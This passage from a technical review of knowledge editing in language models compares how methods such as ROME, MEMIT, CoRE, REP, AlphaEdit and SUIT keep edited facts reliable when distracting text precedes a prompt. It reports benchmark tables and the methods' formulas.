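Another control trained each edit towards a different fact's answer. After 100 edits, it reproduced the full loss of spread seen with the more aggressive LoRA, so Anand treats that loss as a side effect of fine-tuning. The list of tested models includes no such control for gentle LoRA, so the gentle LoRA result could also be a side effect of fine-tuning.

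Anand also gave each model the same three retrieved documents per question: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after gentle LoRA. The index also held 600 unrelated documents, but the three competing ones were always retrieved instead, so this test doesn't measure whether edited models are more easily distracted by irrelevant text.

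AlphaEdit scored 2.9% on the retrieval test, but its MMLU score had fallen to 27.5%, near the 25% expected from guessing. In the *SUIT* experiments, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits barely affected Llama-3's general ability. Batch size may explain part of the difference, since AlphaEdit's MMLU score in Anand's runs was 57.5% with batches of 200 edits and 22.8% with batches of 50.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, MEMIT also reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. Gentle LoRA again made the model worse at judging documents, but the harm ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 when Anand changed only the order of the edits.

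## Can editing methods make new facts survive a prefix?

Reason-KE helps a model reason past distractors, but only when the edit is in the prompt. An edit in the weights needs a different fix, because a prefix can make it fail by shifting the subject's key, bringing up the original answer, or both. Researchers have tried training the edit with distracting text in front of the prompt, correcting the key when it drifts, and extracting the question from the surrounding text. Each method helps in some tests, but none fully restores the edit's success rate.

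### Longer texts during editing

ROME computes its key and value using short random texts placed before the subject. Ma and colleagues tried longer and more complex texts in a trial of 1,000 CounterFact edits. The baseline scores match their earlier results for the 7B Llama model. They also tested two repairs that change the edited model's input, not the edit itself. One, tested in two versions, extracts the question from the long input before the model answers. The other replaces pronouns with the subject's name. The table gives the percentage of outputs with the new answer.

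| Prompt | ROME | Longer texts at editing | Extraction, version A | Extraction, version B | Pronouns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After the subject's profile | 55.6 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 74.0 | 62.6 |
| After the profile, with a pronoun for the subject | 21.0 | 29.0 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 36.8 |
| Fill-in-the-blank sentence | 67.0 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 70.4 | 66.7 |
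| User doubts the answer | 16.9 | 13.5 | 75.5 | 51.3 | 16.9 |

Longer texts at editing time recovered 16.2 of the 44.3 points that ROME lost after a profile.

Extraction should in principle do much better, because the model would be back at 99.9% if extraction returned the original question word for word. But it probably returns a rewording, and ROME scored only 74.7% on rewordings with no passage. The better version scored almost the same after a profile, 74.0%, so extraction may remove the harm from the passage without making the edit more reliable on reworded questions.

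The effect of extraction also varies widely. Version A lowered the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences by 25 points but raised success from 16.9% to 75.5% when a user doubted the answer. The rewritten question presumably leaves out the user's objection, which helps when the objection is wrong but would discard a valid correction. Extraction also adds a step before every answer.

Replacing pronouns helped most on questions that contained one, as expected. It also gained 7 points on questions that already named the subject, and the reason for this is less clear. The pronouns in the profile may matter, but the trial doesn't test this.

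Ma and colleagues call the trial a feasibility study and give no scores for neighbouring subjects. Those scores matter most for the longer texts, the only one of these repairs that changes the edit itself, because a stronger edit could also affect other subjects more.

### Practising with text about the answer

CoRE, the editor that Park and colleagues introduced with CHED, also changes the texts used during editing, but chooses them for relevance. It follows MEMIT's procedure with two changes.

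1. Build 15 short prefixes for the fact: five around the subject, five around the original answer and five around the new answer. For Tim Cook, these would be sentences about Tim Cook, Apple and Amazon.
2. Put each prefix before the edit prompt, record the subject's key, and average the 15 keys.
3. Search for a value vector that makes the model give the new answer after all 15 prefixes, while also keeping the model's internal states similar from one prefix to the next.
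4. Update the weights as MEMIT does, so that the averaged key returns approximately the new value.

Park and colleagues settled on 15 because using more prefixes, up to 18, barely increased how much the value vectors varied.

The search in step 3 minimises this loss:

v* = argmin over v of [L_orig(v) + L_prefix]

L_prefix = (λ / LD) Σ_ℓ Σ_{i<j} ‖h_i^ℓ − h_j^ℓ‖²

L_orig is MEMIT's own loss, which rewards a high probability for the new answer and penalises changes to the model's output after "Tim Cook is a". In the added penalty, h_i^ℓ is the internal state at layer ℓ when prefix i comes first, L is the number of layers included, D is the length of each state vector, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The inner sum adds the squared distances between the states for every pair of prefixes, which makes 105 pairs for 15 prefixes. This sum is proportional to the sum of each state's squared distance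 from the average state, so the penalty pulls the 15 states towards their mean. On Llama-3 and Mistral, the penalty applies to every layer after the edited ones.

The prefixes plausibly help with both causes of failure. Averaging over relevant text should bring the stored key closer to the keys that similar text produces later. The value also has to produce "Amazon" even after a sentence about Apple, so the search for it has to compensate for the extra support that sentence gives the original answer.

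The table compares MEMIT with CoRE after 1,000 edits, first with the prefixes alone and then with the penalty added. Success is measured by the 50-token rule.

| Model | Method | No prefix | Original answer named | Original answer's hop words | Neighbours | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 34.7 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3 | CoRE, prefixes only | 92.7 | 49.8 | 80.1 | 35.3 | 47.6 |
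| Llama-3 | CoRE, with penalty | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 34.8 | 47.6 |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 86.5 | 50.5 | 71.0 | 25.9 | 45.8 |
| Mistral | CoRE, prefixes only | 86.6 | 58.8 | 74.2 | 24.2 | 45.1 |
| Mistral | CoRE, with penalty | 88.3 | 63.0 | 79.8 | 25.6 | 45.3 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 92.8 | 48.9 | 69.3 | 26.3 | – |
| GPT-J | CoRE, prefixes only | 94.3 | 54.3 | 76.0 | 24.7 | – |
| GPT-J | CoRE, with penalty | 93.8 | 59.0 | 76.7 | 24.8 | – |

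On Llama-3, the original answer's hop words lower MEMIT's score by 18.2 points and CoRE's by 9.3, so CoRE removes about half of the harm. It removes a little under half on Mistral and about a quarter on GPT-J. A sentence that names the original answer still lowers CoRE's score by 37 points on Llama-3, compared with 44.5 for MEMIT. Much of that loss probably comes from the model copying the original answer or mentioning it later, so no change to the edit is likely to remove it all.

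The hop-word results are also the fairer test of CoRE, because CoRE builds its practice prefixes from the subject and the two answers, and three of CHED's six kinds of prefix use those same words. CoRE does not build prefixes from hop words, but success after the original answer's hop words still rose by 7 to 10 points on all three models.

CoRE does little more damage than MEMIT to neighbouring facts and general ability. On Llama-3 and Mistral, its scores on both were within half a point of MEMIT's. On GPT-J, its score on neighbouring facts was 1.5 points lower, while its scores on the two general tests that Park and colleagues ran there were nearly the same. On Llama-3, both CoRE and MEMIT damage neighbouring facts. PMET almost entirely avoids this damage, but far fewer of its edits succeed after a prefix.

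On GPT-J, where EMMET does only modest damage, it scores higher than CoRE after the original answer's hop words (79.2% vs. 76.7%) and after sentences that name that answer (61.1% vs. 59.0%).

### How strong should the penalty be?

After the original answer's hop words, the penalty added 3.0 points on Llama-3, 5.6 on Mistral and 0.7 on GPT-J, beyond the gains from the prefixes. The models with larger gains also had larger chosen values of λ (0.04, 0.1 and 0.0002, respectively), but these values can't be compared directly because internal states may differ in size between models.

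Park and colleagues chose λ based on general ability, repetition and success with no prefix. They did not use CHED for this choice, which makes the CHED gains more convincing. A larger λ tended to improve general ability and reduce repetition but lower success with no prefix. The paper doesn't describe how λ affected success after a prefix, so a λ chosen for robustness might do better there than the one used, with somewhat lower success when there is no prefix.

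CoRE also did better in the chat format. Under the 10-token rule on Llama-3, it scored 84.9% when a user's message contained one of the original answer's hop words, compared with 73.9% for MEMIT. After a random sentence from the user, CoRE scored 92.2%. Its score was thus 7.3 points lower after relevant text than after random text, about half of MEMIT's 13.5-point difference. In continuous text, the difference was only 1.6 points for CoRE and 5.9 for MEMIT.

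When the prefix was continuous text containing the original answer's hop words, CoRE also gave the new answer a higher average probability than MEMIT did, 89.7% compared with 70.6%. This should help somewhat with prefixes harder than CHED's. But Park and colleagues did not test CoRE with long profiles or documents, and all of its practice prefixes are short.

### Moving a drifting key back

CoRE makes the edit more tolerant of different keys but doesn't stop a key from moving. Yan and colleagues designed an add-on, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), that moves the key back before it reaches the edited weights. It works with all the locate-then-edit methods they tested.

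REP adds a small trained network, an adapter, between the key and the edited matrix. It changes a key k as follows:

k̂ = f_gate(k) ∘ f_proj(k) + k

Here f_proj(k) is a proposed correction with the same length as the key, and f_gate(k) is a single number per token that sets how much of the correction to apply. In use, the gate opens only if this number exceeds a threshold, which Yan and colleagues set at 0.9. When the gate is closed, k̂ equals k and the layer behaves as it would without REP.

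They train the adapter for ten steps on keys from reworded versions of the subject's name in various contexts. The loss has two parts:

L = −|(k̂_s / ‖k̂_s‖)ᵀ C⁻¹k*| + α · MSE(k̂*, k*)

The first part of the loss falls as the corrected key k̂_s lines up with the edit's own key k*. It uses the same product with C⁻¹k* that sets the match m(k), so training directly targets the quantity that determines how much of the edit gets through. Dividing by the length of k̂_s prevents the adapter from lowering the loss just by making the key longer. The second part, weighted by α, is the mean squared difference between k* before and after the adapter. It penalizes the adapter for moving the one key that already works.

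For each fact, Yan and colleagues trained the adapter on half of their test texts and held out the other half. With single CounterFact edits on Llama-2-7B, REP raised ROME's success on reworded subjects from 61.0% to 88.0% for wordings used in training and from 62.6% to 75.5% for unseen ones. With a prefix of 512 tokens of random Wikipedia text, success rose only from 89.8% to 91.7% for texts used in training.

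The next table gives scores for three editors on CounterFact, tested on unseen texts and wordings. Each cell shows the score without REP, then with it. "Neighbours" is the share of related facts that the edit left intact.

| Model | Editor | After random text | Reworded subject | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | ROME | 89.8 → 91.3 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama-2 | MEMIT | 94.3 → 94.2 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
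| Llama-2 | EMMET | 83.0 → 88.6 | 60.9 → 82.9 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| Mistral | ROME | 94.4 → 94.7 | 71.8 → 84.8 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 94.0 → 94.3 | 82.4 → 89.2 | 89.2 → 85.5 |
| Mistral | EMMET | 91.4 → 92.9 | 73.5 → 90.2 | 92.5 → 89.9 |
| Qwen2 | ROME | 93.9 → 95.8 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2 | MEMIT | 96.6 → 96.9 | 74.8 → 89.7 | 90.3 → 81.8 |
| Qwen2 | EMMET | 96.7 → 97.4 | 70.5 → 89.2 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

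REP works well for reworded subjects but helps little with preceding text. With random text in front, only EMMET on Llama-2 gained more than 2 points, and several of the other changes are too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. The gains were small partly because there was less to recover, but even on texts used to train the adapter, REP recovered only 1.9 of the 10.2 points that ROME had lost on Llama-2, compared with 27 of 39 for reworded subjects.

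If key shift caused nearly all the failures after random text, and the adapter had restored the keys, most of those edits should have worked again. Either the adapter did not restore the keys, or something else caused the failures, such as the instability that unedited models show after irrelevant text. Yan and colleagues don't report how far the corrected keys moved, which would help to decide between these explanations. They also tested only unrelated passages, so we don't know how well REP works after a related sentence, such as one about FIBA.

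How much REP harms neighbouring facts depends strongly on the model. Yan and colleagues report a loss of under 1.6 points, but that figure applies only to Llama-2. On Qwen2, REP lowered scores on neighbouring facts by 4.6 points for ROME, 8.5 for MEMIT and 16.1 for EMMET. A plausible explanation is that the gate also opens for neighbouring subjects whose keys resemble the edited one, and the adapter then pulls them towards the edit. Raising the threshold or α protects neighbours better, but beyond some point it also reduces the gains in robustness.

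On zsRE, REP also lowered success on the bare question with almost every editor and model. With ROME on Mistral, for example, success on the bare question fell from 97.2% to 93.1%, while success after unseen random text rose only from 78.3% to 79.1%.

All of these tests used one edit at a time. Each new fact needs its own training, and it isn't clear how REP would handle a thousand facts whose keys must all be moved in different directions. Yan and colleagues list this as an open problem.

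### Limiting where an edit can reach

AlphaEdit and SUIT were built to protect the rest of the model, but both also score well above MEMIT on CHED, possibly because of how they work.

AlphaEdit takes MEMIT's approach and adds a restriction on the weight change Δ. As *SUIT* presents it, the formula is:

Δ = RKᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes wanted in their values, v* − v. K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, and I is the identity matrix. P is a projection matrix computed from the keys of facts the edit should leave alone. It removes the part of a key that lies in the directions those protected keys occupy, so Pk₀ = 0 for any protected key k₀. Rearranging the formula puts P at the far right, which gives Δk₀ = 0. The layer therefore returns the same output for k₀ as before the edit.

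The same algebra applies when a prefix moves the subject's key from k to k + d. If the shift d lies in the protected directions, Δ(k + d) = Δk, and the edit contributes as much as it did without the prefix. Those directions cover much of how keys vary in ordinary text, so they could plausibly cover much of the shift that ordinary text causes. This is an inference from the formula, and testing it would require measuring Δk for AlphaEdit with and without a prefix. The old weights also respond to the shift, and AlphaEdit does not prevent the prefix from supplying the original answer by another route. In the reversion cases that Xie and colleagues selected, AlphaEdit returned to the original answer more often than ROME or MEMIT did.

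SUIT uses the same formula but also restricts the two vectors that go into it. For the key, the aim is to keep only what distinguishes one subject from another:

1. Collect the keys of 10,000 subjects, taken from a dataset called PARAREL.
2. Find the strongest directions in this collection by singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into ordered directions. Keep enough of them to account for a chosen share of the total.
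3. Treat these as directions that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun, and subtract them from the key of the subject being edited.

Discarding the strongest directions makes sense because the decomposition, as described, doesn't subtract the average key first, so those directions will largely reflect what the keys have in common.

For the value, SUIT limits the change to two directions, w₁ for the new answer and w₂ for the original one, and swaps how much of each the internal state h contains:

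δ′ = (hᵀw₂ − hᵀw₁)w₁ + (hᵀw₁ − hᵀw₂)w₂

If h has 6 units along the "Apple" direction and 1 along the "Amazon" direction, adding δ′ leaves 1 along "Apple" and 6 along "Amazon", provided the two directions are perpendicular. SUIT searches for the w₁ and w₂ that make the new answer most probable, with a penalty that keeps them close to perpendicular.

This swap weakens the original answer as well as strengthening the new one, which should help against reversion. But it changes only the state at the subject's last token, so a word like "iPhone" earlier in the text can still send its own signal to the end of the prompt. It also gives the new answer only about as much support as the original had, which is probably a smaller margin than a ROME edit leaves. The CHED scores are consistent with this mixed effect, since SUIT probably resists prefixes only slightly better than AlphaEdit.

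### Edits that depend on their own context

Practising an edit with text in front could create the opposite problem, where the model recalls a fact only after the kind of text it was learned with. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* found this in models trained on whole passages. That training minimises the usual next-token loss:

L = −Σ_t log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

During training, the model predicts each token x_t from all the tokens before it, so it never trains on the last sentence of a passage without the sentences that precede it.

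CoRE doesn't seem to have this problem, probably because its 15 prefixes differ and the penalty discourages reliance on any one of them. With no prefix, its success was slightly higher than MEMIT's on CounterFact with all three models, and the two were within 2 points of each other on zsRE questions. Using longer texts during editing didn't reduce ROME's success on the bare prompt either. REP's losses on bare zsRE questions probably have a different cause, since its adapter can push a key away from the edit even if that key already worked.

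CoRE could also make a model ignore genuine updates. Five of its practice prefixes concern the original answer, and the search always rewards the new one. This makes the edit hold after a sentence about Apple, but if a user writes that Tim Cook has left Amazon and returned to Apple, the model should say "Apple". CHED's prefixes are meant to distract, so its scores don't show whether an edit that ignores irrelevant hints also ignores genuine updates. Running CoRE and MEMIT on prefixes that explicitly replace the edited fact would measure this effect, with unedited models given the same prefixes as the baseline.
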